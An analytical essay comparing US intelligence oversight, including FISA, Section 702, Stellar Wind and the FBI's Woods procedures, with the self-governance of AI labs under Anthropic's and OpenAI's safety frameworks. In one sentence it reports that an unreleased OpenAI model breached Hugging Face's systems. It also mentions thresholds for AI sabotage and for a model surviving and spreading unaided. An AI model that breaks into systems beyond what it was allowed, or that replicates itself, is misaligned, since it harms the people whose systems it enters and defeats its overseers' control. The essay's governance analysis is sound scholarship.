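# What the compliance record of intelligence oversight predicts for AI lab self-governance

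## How intelligence agencies and AI companies police themselves

American intelligence agencies read private messages in secret, and the people concerned almost never find out. Plaintiffs and reporters, who help hold other parts of government to account, therefore have little information to use. Since the late 1970s the United States has instead relied on checks that operate mostly inside the government and out of public view: agency lawyers, compliance officers, Justice Department auditors, inspectors general, two committees of Congress and a court that sits in secret. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have set up checks that look rather similar on paper. They publish policies on what protections a dangerous model needs, and appoint officers, advisory groups and board committees to apply them.

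Intelligence agencies have policed themselves for almost fifty years, and declassified court opinions, audits and inspectors' reports show in some detail how their checks performed, including when they failed. AI companies have been doing it for about three years, and outsiders know much less about what happened in that time. The agencies' record is one of the best available guides to how a company's safety policy will work under pressure, provided the two systems are alike in the relevant ways.

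### The scandals of 1975 and the law that followed

In 1975 a presidential commission under Nelson Rockefeller and two congressional committees, under Otis Pike and Frank Church, investigated what the intelligence agencies had been doing to Americans. The Church Committee's cases included the FBI's use of wiretaps and hidden microphones against Martin Luther King Jr. The inquiries found surveillance outside the law, often for partisan ends, according to *A Cult of Rules*, a Just Security essay on the origins of the present oversight system. The remedy was a bargain under which oversight would become much stronger but stay secret.

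The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) put a large part of that bargain into law. It generally required the government to get something close to a warrant before wiretapping someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the surveillance court, or FISC) to issue these orders. A judge on the court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and normally hears only the government's side.

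FISA also introduced minimization procedures. A wiretap on a foreign embassy picks up the Americans who call it, and these written rules limit how much of that material an agency may keep, use and pass on. The Attorney General approves the rules, and once the court signs off, they carry the force of a court order. An agency that breaches them has to tell a judge and fix the problem. The judge's response can range from criticism that embarrasses a few lawyers to withdrawal of approval for a whole program.

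The Church Committee proposed many new rules and gave government lawyers the job of seeing that the agencies followed them. Just Security calls the result legalism, a term from the political theorist Judith Shklar for the belief that acting morally means following rules. Many career intelligence officers disliked it. Richard Willard, who joined the Justice Department early in the Reagan administration, recalled "enormous pent-up hostility in the intelligence community toward lawyers" and found officials drafting a presidential order that would have all but ended the Attorney General's oversight. Willard got the draft changed. The resulting order, Executive Order 12333, still governs the large amount of surveillance that FISA does not cover, mostly abroad. Under the order, the Attorney General approves written procedures, but no judge takes part and nobody formally checks how the agencies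 carry them out. FISA surveillance is therefore watched more closely, and most of the public record comes from it.

### One search, from analyst to Congress

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, removed the requirement for an individual court order to target foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence instead send the court a certification containing their rules for choosing targets, for minimization and for searching what they collect. The court either approves the certification for up to a year or orders them to fix it. The agencies can then compel American phone and internet companies to hand over the messages of particular foreigners, without a judge reviewing the individual names. The Director's office estimates that there were 349,823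 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a community news site's summary of the law.

The collection also includes messages from Americans who write to a target. The number of these Americans is unknown, and the agencies say they have found no accurate, repeatable way to estimate it. Searching the collection with a term that identifies an American is called a US-person query, and the long fight over Section 702 is largely about these searches.

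Suppose an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) suspects that foreign hackers are planning to attack an American water company, and wants to search messages the agency has already collected for the company's email addresses. The company counts as a US person, because the term includes American corporations as well as citizens and permanent residents. The search can only return messages that a foreign target sent, received or possessed.

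The intelligence agencies describe what happens next in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a brochure they published ahead of the law's April 2026 expiry date. They wanted the law renewed, so their account is good evidence of how they intend the process to work, but not of how well it works.

The analyst first records a justification. The NSA's lawyers and compliance staff must then review the search term before the analyst may search the content of messages. Some terms also need approval from more senior officials, up to the NSA's director. (The FBI, whose searches have caused most of the problems, has different approval rules.) If the search turns up something useful, the minimization procedures apply. A report will normally replace the company's name with a phrase such as "named U.S. person #1", unless readers need the name to understand the intelligence. After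 a set period, the agency must delete any data it has not put through minimization.

Everyone involved up to this point works for the NSA, and outsiders review the work only after the search. The Justice Department, through its National Security Division (NSD), checks every US-person query and every decision to target a foreigner. At least every two months, the department and the Director of National Intelligence's office also review each agency that holds the raw messages. If the analyst broke a rule, even by mistyping an address, the government has to report it as a compliance incident to the surveillance court and Congress.

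The court does not approve individual searches in advance. It has most of its leverage once a year, when the certification expires and the judges consider the agencies' compliance history before approving another. Congress receives regular reports and the list of breaches, and it can change the law or let it lapse.

Each agency has an inspector general, an official inside the institution who investigates it and reports to its head and to Congress. Inspectors general do not handle the water-company search as it moves through the process. They are useful because they can later review the work of the people who do.

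### Where Section 702 stands

As of early December 2026, the oversight chain is still operating, but its time is limited because Section 702 has lapsed. Congress had set the law to expire on April 20, then extended it briefly. On June 11 the House failed to pass a further extension, and on June 12 the law lapsed for the first time since its passage. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), from EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for tighter limits on the program, had predicted the lapse the day before.

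Collection has continued despite the lapse. Under the law's transition rules, existing orders stay in force until they expire, and the court had already approved another year of collection. Its opinion, which remains secret, is dated March 17, 2026, according to a senators' letter quoted in Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), so the agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027. The old statute still governs orders made under it, and the court keeps its oversight role, so the checks on our analyst still apply.

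If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally have to return to the 1978 procedure of seeking a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service notes that in June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to have an executive order drafted to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order would presumably rest on the president's own authority, without the court's involvement.

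Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew Section 702 before the newly elected Congress arrived. Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups opposed renewal without major reforms, and have long wanted the agencies to get a warrant before searching the data for Americans. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the annual defense bill.

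### One model, from evaluation to board

An AI company's counterpart to this is a safety framework, a published policy that ties what a model can do to the safeguards the company should have in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was an early example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that first version defined capability levels and the protections each one required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. Companies have since revised their frameworks, and Anthropic completely rewrote its own in February 2026, but the basic form of thresholds paired with safeguards remains.

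OpenAI runs evaluations, which test whether a model can do particular dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer system. It then compares the results with the two capability thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*, High and Critical. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. OpenAI's model Astra recently crossed one of these thresholds.

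In August 2026 OpenAI said that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it did, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI meant that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework that sets this threshold in August, after another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

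Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews it under the framework. The group is made up of company leaders from different departments, who recommend what kind of safeguards the model needs and how strong they should be. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Leadership's power to overrule the group makes this review weaker than the NSA's legal review of search terms, since an analyst may not run a search if the term fails.

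Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, relies on a Risk Report instead of a standing review board. The company publishes the report every three to six months and uses it to compare its models with four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns AI systems that have enough access, and that people rely on heavily enough, for sabotage to be plausible. The fourth concerns automated research. A model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected AI progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation.

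At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, builds its case on misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) from numbered claims such as "Threat modeling is sufficient". It also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the assessment. The file then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. They then send their decision and the file to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing the directors.

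The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning that its model adds relatively little danger given what rivals' models already pose.

Anthropic's reports are not tied to its release schedule, so the company may start using a powerful model internally between two reports. The next report must then explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable, which makes the report an after-the-fact review. One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves deployments, handles reports that the company has broken its own policy, and proposes changes to that policy. The intelligence system divides comparable work among at least three offices, one of them in a different department.

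Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework has the same basic form, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels.

The companies created these policies themselves, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its policy as voluntary. Laws in California and the European Union now also impose some duties, which OpenAI addresses in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When it released that document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

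| | A search at the NSA | A model at OpenAI | A model at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Statute and court-approved procedures | Company policy | Company policy |
| Internal review | Agency lawyers and compliance staff | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, with criticism from colleagues |
| Who decides | The reviewers; for some terms, agency leaders too | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
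| Who oversees the decision | NSD, which checks every US-person query | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Outside body that can call a halt | Surveillance court, Congress | None in the framework | None in the policy, unless the trust counts as outside |

The two columns match fairly well in the upper rows but badly in the last. Both systems have internal specialists who review a proposal and superiors who can be brought into the review. The agencies also answer to a judge who can refuse next year's certification, whereas under the frameworks alone, a company's executives answer only to its own directors.

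### Three questions to ask of a check

Whether a check "works" is too vague a question to settle with evidence. Splitting it into three questions helps, because a check can do well on one and do nothing for the others.

One test of internal oversight is whether it stopped an act beforehand. A lawyer who rejects a search term has done this, and so has a review board that makes a company add a safeguard it would otherwise have skipped, even if the company then releases the model. Evidence is scarce because refusals seldom become public and abandoned plans leave little trace. Approval rates don't help much either, since a reviewer who approves everything may do so without scrutiny, or may be so strict that nobody bothers to submit a bad request.

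One test of self-policing is whether an organization finds and corrects breaches after they happen. An auditor who discovers an improper search after its results have gone into a dozen reports has found the breach but corrected little. The intelligence record has the most evidence on this question because the agencies must record their violations and report them to a court.

The third question is whether the check changed what the institution was trying to do. This is the hardest to show, and people easily mistake good results on the other two for an answer to it. Just Security points out that the surveillance court has sometimes criticized the government for breaking a minimization rule and, in the same opinion, agreed to relax the rule. The check had some effect, since the breach came to light, but the agency kept its aims and the court loosened the rule. Something similar happened on a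 far larger scale after the attacks of September 2001. The NSA monitored Americans' phone and internet use and searched the resulting database millions of times, for much of that period with the surveillance court's approval. Lawyers prepared the applications and judges signed them, while the agency continued to pursue its original aims.

For an AI company, the equivalent would be a safety policy that changes which models the company sets out to build, or how fast. Delaying a launch by a month while engineers finish a safeguard is a real effect, but it belongs under the first question. Following the procedure does not answer any of the three questions. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, and that review is designed not to assess outcomes.

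## Who decides what the rules mean

A reviewer who checks whether an organization followed its rules has to take those rules as given, but the organization can often change them. It can reinterpret a word or replace the text, and either way it may carry on much as before without committing a violation. Such changes can be honest, since rules written for telephones need interpreting once people use email, and a safety policy from 2023 was bound to contain some mistakes. But we can learn little from a clean compliance record until we know who chose the interpretation and whether the organization had already decided what it wanted to do.

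The best-documented American example is Stellar Wind, the surveillance program that President George W. Bush began after September 11, 2001. Inspectors general from five agencies interviewed about 200 people and gave a partial account in the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) was much longer and secret. The government released more of the secret material only after the New York Times sued, according to Techdirt's *George W. Bush Tried To Retroactively Declare Illegal, Unconstitutional NSA Surveillance Legal* (2015). Several of the program's main defenders refused interviews, so both reports rely on the officials who objected to it.

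### One lawyer, working alone

Shortly after the September 11 attacks, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA, whether the agency could do more against terrorism. Hayden replied that it could not within its existing authority. When asked what he might do with more authority, Hayden listed what would be useful and technically feasible. That list became the basis of the surveillance program that President Bush authorized on October 4, 2001, and renewed about every 45 days.

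Under these orders, the NSA collected three kinds of material without going to the surveillance court. It intercepted the contents of international calls and emails when it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda, and it gathered phone metadata and email metadata in bulk. Metadata shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. FISA prohibited electronic surveillance that no statute authorized.

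John Ashcroft, the Attorney General, certified the first order "as to form and legality" the day he learned of the program. No law required his signature. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, told investigators that it reassured the NSA and the private companies whose help the program needed. He added that it would be useful, for "purely political considerations", if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the program.

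John Yoo completed the first legal opinion that directly defended the program about four weeks later, on November 2. He worked in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the White House and the Attorney General on what the law allows. The White House had kept the program secret from everyone else in that office, including Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, who told investigators that he learned of Yoo's work on it from the press.

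By its own terms, FISA is the exclusive means of conducting this kind of surveillance. Yoo argued that reading it that way would unconstitutionally restrict the president's power as commander in chief, so it could only be a "safe harbor", a procedure the government could use if it wished. His opinion left out a section of FISA that allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war. This was a serious omission, because Congress would have had little reason to include that exception if FISA didn't apply in wartime. Yoo also ignored the Supreme Court's leading case on a president who defies Congress during a war, and described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

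The NSA's lawyers might have caught the factual errors in the opinions, but they never saw the text. Robert Deitz, the agency's general counsel, asked David Addington, the vice president's lawyer, for a copy. Addington refused, but read him "a paragraph or two" over a secure phone line. In late 2003 the NSA's inspector general wanted the opinions for an audit, and Addington refused again. Deitz still advised Hayden that the program was lawful. Another senior NSA lawyer saw no need to read the opinions and mainly wanted to know whether "Justice was comfortable with it".

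Everyone could point to someone else's approval. Hayden was reassured by Ashcroft's signature, and Ashcroft signed about 20 times on Yoo's advice. Investigators found no sign that Yoo had checked the analysis with the NSA. The program had a legal opinion on file and a new certificate about every six weeks, so to an outsider with a checklist it would have looked as if it had careful legal review.

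Each renewal also depended on a new assessment of the terrorist threat. CIA analysts wrote the early assessments without knowing their purpose. The director's chief of staff then added a closing paragraph, originally supplied by a senior White House official, that recommended continuing the surveillance. Staff who later took over the work called the documents "scary memos" and understood that the program would probably continue if they described a threat. According to the Offices of Inspectors General, no director ever declined to sign an assessment.

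### March 2004

Yoo left in May 2003. Patrick Philbin, who took over advising Ashcroft on the program, visited the NSA three times that summer to learn how it worked, and concluded that "the whole legal analysis was screwed up". But he told Ashcroft in August that better reasoning would probably support the same conclusions, and advised him to keep signing. Jack Goldsmith, who became head of the Office of Legal Counsel in October, joined the reassessment once the White House agreed to give him access to the program. By the end of 2003, only five Justice Department officials outside the FBI had known about the program.

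The two lawyers eventually found an argument that they thought covered most of it. Congress had authorized military force against those responsible for the attacks, and they reasoned that this authority included intercepting the enemy's communications. They could not justify the rest this way, so on March 6, 2004, five days before the current order was due to expire, they told the White House that some activities had to stop.

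Ashcroft was by then in the hospital with severe pancreatitis, and his deputy, James Comey, was acting Attorney General. On March 9 Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that refusing to approve the program would put "thousands" of lives at risk, but Comey would not sign. The next evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, took the order to Ashcroft in intensive care. Ashcroft set out his own legal objections, said he was no longer the Attorney General, and pointed at Comey.

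Bush signed a new order the following morning, and Gonzales certified it in place of the Justice Department. The order asserted that the president's constitutional powers overrode any conflicting law, including FISA. It also stated that the Attorney General had approved the same activities all along, although Ashcroft later wrote that he had misunderstood what some of them involved when he signed the earlier orders. Techdirt reports that, under the new wording, the NSA did not "acquire" the metadata it swept up until it searched for something in it. The agency could therefore hold an enormous number of records without having "acquired" them under the order.

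Addington asked Hayden whether the NSA would continue without the Justice Department's approval. Hayden agreed to continue, citing the support of congressional leaders, the view of the NSA's lawyers and the Justice Department's approvals over the previous two and a half years. The last reason is strange, since the department had just concluded that those approvals rested on bad advice.

Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller all drafted letters of resignation, and other officials were prepared to follow. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone on March 12. On March 16 Gonzales still insisted, in a letter to Comey, that the president had settled for the whole executive branch what the law meant. The next day Bush decided to end the activities that the Justice Department couldn't support.

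The Office of the Inspector General judged that the prospect of mass resignations "appears to have been a significant factor", but it could not interview the people who would know for certain. Gonzales denied that this was the reason and declined to give another. I find his denial hard to reconcile with the timing. The lawyers had been objecting since December, and the White House gave way within a week of learning that they might leave.

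### What stopped, and what came back

The released volume blacks out the activity that caused the fight. It was apparently the bulk collection of internet metadata, according to the Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet 'metadata' logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft*. That article draws on a draft NSA report leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Salon's *George W. Bush's false heroes* (2014) likewise reports that Bush agreed to shut down domestic collection of this data. The change took effect on March 26.

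The pause in bulk collection of email metadata lasted less than four months. In July 2004 the surveillance court's presiding judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved the collection under a different part of FISA, which covers "pen registers", devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. Investigators had traditionally attached one to a particular suspect's line. Government lawyers pointed out that nothing in the definition limited a device to one user. They conceded that the overwhelming majority of the messages would have no connection to terrorism.

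Addington had opposed going to the court at all. James Baker, the department's lawyer for surveillance cases, recalled him saying, "We are one bomb away from getting rid of this obnoxious Court." But going to the court did bring new limits. The government's application proposed giving ten analysts access to the archive and requiring one of seven senior officials to approve each search, based on specific facts linking an email address to terrorism.

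Other parts of the program later moved under court orders, phone metadata in May 2006 and the interception of calls and emails in January 2007. *NSA Surveillance* (Kadidal, 2014) recounts that one judge approved the interceptions but others soon refused to, and that the administration then turned to Congress. The resulting 2008 law created Section 702 and, according to the Offices of Inspectors General, gave the government broader powers over international communications than Bush's original orders had.

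Kadidal, a lawyer at the Center for Constitutional Rights, which sued over the program, concludes that the surveillance stayed "remarkably consistent" while the legal arguments for it kept changing. This seems right about what the NSA collected, but it understates the change in who could interfere. Before July 2004, a White House lawyer could refuse to let the NSA read the legal opinion it was acting on. Afterward, a judge could attach conditions and ask whether the agency had met them. But that change came only after the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI threatened to resign, and the agency still got almost everything it had wanted.

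### A haystack made of relevant hay

The phone records case shows how much can depend on the meaning of one word, "relevant". Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI ask the court for "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. The earlier law had covered only records about a specific person or entity, and only from a few kinds of business, such as hotels, storage facilities and car rental firms. According to Brookings (2016), the House Judiciary Committee wanted only a limited expansion of surveillance powers in 2001 and insisted that most of the new provisions expire after four years unless Congress renewed them.

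By early 2006, reporters at USA Today were asking about the phone records, which the NSA had been collecting on the president's authority alone. The paper published its story on May 11. On May 23 the government asked the surveillance court to order phone companies to hand over records of all their customers' calls, including local ones, and the court agreed the next day.

The government's lawyers argued that the NSA's whole archive of call data was relevant because it contained the relevant records and analysts could not find them without the rest. An analyst took a suspicious number, looked up the numbers in contact with it, and then looked up the contacts of those numbers. Nobody could know in advance which call would turn out to link two terrorists, the lawyers said, so the method worked only if the NSA already held a broad archive. They expected analysts to examine about one record in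 four million.

The government could also cite a precedent. In the 2004 email order, the court had called relevance a relatively low standard and deferred to the executive branch's judgment of what intelligence might prove significant. The government now told the court that phone records were relevant for the same reason, so a reading adopted to rescue the email program became the authority for the phone records program under a different statute.

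The obvious objection is that a word that covers every phone call in the country no longer excludes anything. Just Security's *The Surveillance State's Legalism Isn't About Morals, It's About Manipulating the Rules* argues similarly that judges have traditionally asked how particular evidence relates to a particular suspicion, and that bulk collection has no such link. It also notes that the judge who approved the phone program in 2006 wrote no opinion explaining why. The court did limit searches, but the NSA broke those limits daily for more than two years, partly by reading "archived data" narrowly.

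The court kept renewing the program roughly every 90 days. Snowden's disclosures made it public in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court, which heard from the program's opponents as well as the government, ruled that it exceeded what Section 215 allowed. Congress revised the law in the USA Freedom Act, as EPIC recounts. The bulk program ended that year, and the NSA then had to request records connected to particular search terms. The New York Times reported in August 2019 that the Trump administration had acknowledged this narrower system was dysfunctional and suspended, while asking Congress to make the power permanent (Savage, 2019).

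So the broad reading of "relevant" survived seven years of secret renewals and about two years of public argument.

### "Can we?" and "should we?"

Margo Schlanger, a law professor and former civil rights officer at the Department of Homeland Security, thinks the problem is more fundamental than misinterpretation of the rules. In *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014), she defines intelligence legalism by three features: rules with the status of law, some limited enforcement by a court, and power for lawyers. An agency organized this way puts much more effort into asking whether it may lawfully do something than into asking whether it should.

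Legal rules are a poor substitute for asking that second question, as Schlanger explains in Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*. Courts interpreting the Constitution set a minimum, above which the government has plenty of room for errors and differences of opinion. FISA tells agencies to protect Americans' information only as far as this is consistent with the need for foreign intelligence, so a genuine intelligence need overrides privacy, however great the harm. An agency can comply with both the Constitution and FISA and still run a program whose harms exceed its benefits.

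Compliance may even make this worse. It takes up most of the attention an agency gives to civil liberties. Schlanger counted more than a dozen offices working on compliance or civil liberties around the NSA, and only two, the newest and smallest, had a role in policy. Officials can also point to a court's approval, which makes it harder for critics to win a political argument about whether the program is a good idea.

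The Stellar Wind record gives this argument considerable support. The lawyers who rebelled in 2004 objected that certain activities lacked legal authority, then helped find authority for them. The CIA never set up a procedure to assess whether the program's intelligence was useful. The Justice Department's inspector general eventually concluded that the program had value in some cases but "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work. That finding would have been more useful before the program's twentieth renewal.

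In a 2015 Jotwell review of Schlanger's article, Peter Shane writes that the remedies she favors include officials inside the agency whose job is to argue for privacy, written assessments of a program's effect on civil liberties, and an advocate to oppose the government in the surveillance court. He stresses how difficult it will be to make such people influential.

Schlanger may be too generous. Just Security's essay on manipulating the rules questions whether the agencies believed in rule-following at all. On this view, their legalism was a pretense, because the White House picked a lawyer who would give the answer it wanted, and the NSA's lawyers ratified decisions that others had already made. The essay's examples include James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, who told the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Clapper later explained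 that to him "collection" meant taking a book off the shelf and reading it.

Defenders of the legal culture find their best evidence in the events of March 2004. Philbin and Goldsmith had inherited a legal opinion that suited everybody above them, and Goldsmith thought that 99 lawyers out of 100 in Philbin's position would have relied on it. They reopened it because they thought legal opinions had to be right, and their superiors then risked their own jobs on the same principle. Goldsmith later argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that lawyers, courts, inspectors and the press had restrained the presidency after 2001 more than most people realized. Even Schlanger accepts that legalism usefully corrected the lawlessness before 1978, and that review by judges has real if limited effects.

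I think both sides are describing the same limit. Lawyers with professional standards can stop an institution from acting on an argument they find indefensible, if they get to read it, but they are much less help once someone finds a defensible argument for the same action.

### Companies that can rewrite the text

An AI company with a voluntary safety framework has less need of ingenious readings, because with its board's approval it can change the words. Anthropic has done so repeatedly. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy called its rungs AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Besides the promise to pause, it included a promise to define the fourth level before the company trained a model that needed the third. The main revisions up to the February 2026 rewrite were these:

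| Version | Loosened or dropped | Added or tightened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longest gap between full rounds of testing rises from three months to six; ability to survive and spread unaided now triggers more testing instead of stricter safeguards | Clearer thresholds, each paired with required safeguards | Seven months before the first release under ASL-3 |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Little | A further threshold for weapons; the threshold for automated research becomes two | Seven weeks before that release |
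| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop theft by employees with access to systems that process the model | Little | Eight days before that release |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause alone if safeguards fall behind | Regular Risk Reports, outside review in some cases, a public roadmap of safety goals | Weeks after Anthropic reported difficulty ruling out a threshold for automated research |

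The May 2025 change is the most awkward for Anthropic. ASL-3 required the company to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. On May 14 Anthropic narrowed the set of employees the protections had to be able to stop. On May 22 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organization Redwood Research, publicly complained that Anthropic had weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. By then Anthropic had also removed from the policy its promise to define the fourth level first.

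In fairness, Anthropic was activating safeguards as a precaution, before it had established that they were necessary. Defending a company against its own trusted engineers is also extremely hard, and a standard that nobody can meet isn't much use. But if the old requirement was unrealistic, Anthropic had many months to say so, and it instead made the change in the week when the requirement was about to take effect.

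Anthropic gave fuller reasons for the 2026 rewrite. Its tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than it had hoped, and it thought one company acting alone might not be able to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. It also argued that the world might become more dangerous if careful developers paused while careless ones continued. These are serious arguments, but Anthropic could have made them in 2023, when it made the promise, because a commitment to pause only puts a company at a disadvantage when competitors keep going. That is also when an outsider would want to rely on the commitment.

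OpenAI wrote the exception into its rules in advance. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards could achieve less. The company says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, satisfy itself that it was not meaningfully adding to the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, which puts it in much the same position as Gonzales and Addington in March 2004, before the resignation letters.

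The companies do have a large advantage over the Bush White House because they publish the text of their policies. Greenblatt could compare two versions of a policy within days, whereas Deitz's agency had been acting on an opinion for weeks and he still could not get a copy.

Anthropic's latest decision also departs from the pattern. On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy counts both expected and observed acceleration, but a company that wanted to avoid declaring the threshold met could easily have denied expecting it. Anthropic took the stricter reading, five days after the outside evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving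 about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

I would not conclude much from this yet. Admitting to reaching a threshold had fewer consequences once the promise to pause was gone. A company can also be taken to court for misleading investors in a securities filing, which gives it a reason to be candid that its own safety policy doesn't.

The intelligence record suggests that a rule comes under the most pressure just before it would stop people from doing something they want to do, and that those people can usually find a respectable argument for changing it. This leads to a prediction about the next five occasions after December 2026 on which Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind announces that a model has reached one of the company's thresholds, or that it cannot rule this out. On at least three of them, the company will have revised its framework, within 90 days before or after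 the announcement, to permit something the old text prohibited for models at that threshold. Clarifications and new reporting duties do not count. If this happens on two occasions or fewer, the prediction is wrong, and the companies' written commitments are sturdier than the history of Stellar Wind suggests.

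## Sign-off by a second office before acting

An obvious remedy for relying on a lone lawyer like Yoo is to require a second office to agree before anyone acts. The NSA analyst with the water company's email addresses needs approval from the agency's lawyers, and OpenAI sends its most dangerous models to a Safety Advisory Group. People in a second office have less invested in the case and may know the rules better. But they usually learn the facts from the office seeking approval, so their agreement adds very little if that office leaves out something important.

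The FBI's applications to wiretap Americans are the best test of this kind of check. Investigators from outside the FBI have twice compared the agents' files with what the lawyers and judges read.

### A document for every fact

The surveillance court normally hears only the government, and the target of a wiretap rarely gets to challenge the application later, so the judge has to trust the FBI's account of the facts. In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 counterterrorism applications. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods procedures, a set of checks meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate".

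The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes how a surveillance application is prepared. The case agent, who runs the investigation, requests surveillance on a form that supervisors and lawyers at several levels of the FBI must approve. A lawyer in the Office of Intelligence, part of the Justice Department's National Security Division, drafts the application from the form and anything else the agent provides. For every factual statement in the application, the agent puts a supporting document in a Woods File. If the case relies on an informant, the agent must also check the application's description of the informant's reliability with the FBI colleague who handles that informant. The agent's supervisor then reviews the file, and both sign a form confirming that the file supports each statement.

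More officials then sign the application. Until 2021, a program manager at FBI headquarters swore that it was true, though the manager typically knew little about the case and relied on the field office. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies the application, and the Attorney General or another senior official approves it. A judge can then authorize surveillance for up to 90 days. For each renewal, the agent must recheck every fact, including those carried over from the previous application.

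Almost everyone in this chain depends on the case agent. The procedures test whether the statements in an application have support, so they cannot reveal a fact that the agent left out. When a statement comes from an informant, the agent needs only a record that the informant said it, and nobody has to confirm that it is true.

### The surveillance of Carter Page

In July 2016 the FBI began investigating whether people connected with Donald Trump's presidential campaign were coordinating with Russia. That October the surveillance court approved an application to monitor the communications of one of them, Carter Page. It renewed the authorization three times, for about 11 months in all.

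The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) examined more than a million documents and drew on interviews with over 100 witnesses. It compared the applications with what the FBI knew when it filed them. It did not second-guess decisions that complied with the rules, or speculate about whether better-informed judges would have denied the applications.

Lawyers did hold the FBI back at first. In August 2016 the investigating team wanted to monitor Page, but lawyers at the FBI, the Office of Intelligence or both decided the team needed more evidence. FBI lawyers also did not support surveillance of George Papadopoulos, a campaign adviser, and the FBI never sought it.

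On September 19, the team received reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's links to Russia. The reports alleged that Page was an intermediary in a "well-developed conspiracy" between the campaign and Moscow. The team went back to the lawyers the same day.

The FBI had no corroboration for these allegations about Page, and the Woods procedures did not require any. The case therefore depended heavily on Steele's reliability. The application described his earlier reporting as "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The procedures required the agents to clear this wording with Steele's handler, but the agents did not do so. The handler told the inspector general that he would have rejected the wording, because most of the earlier reporting was uncorroborated and no prosecutor had used it in a criminal case.

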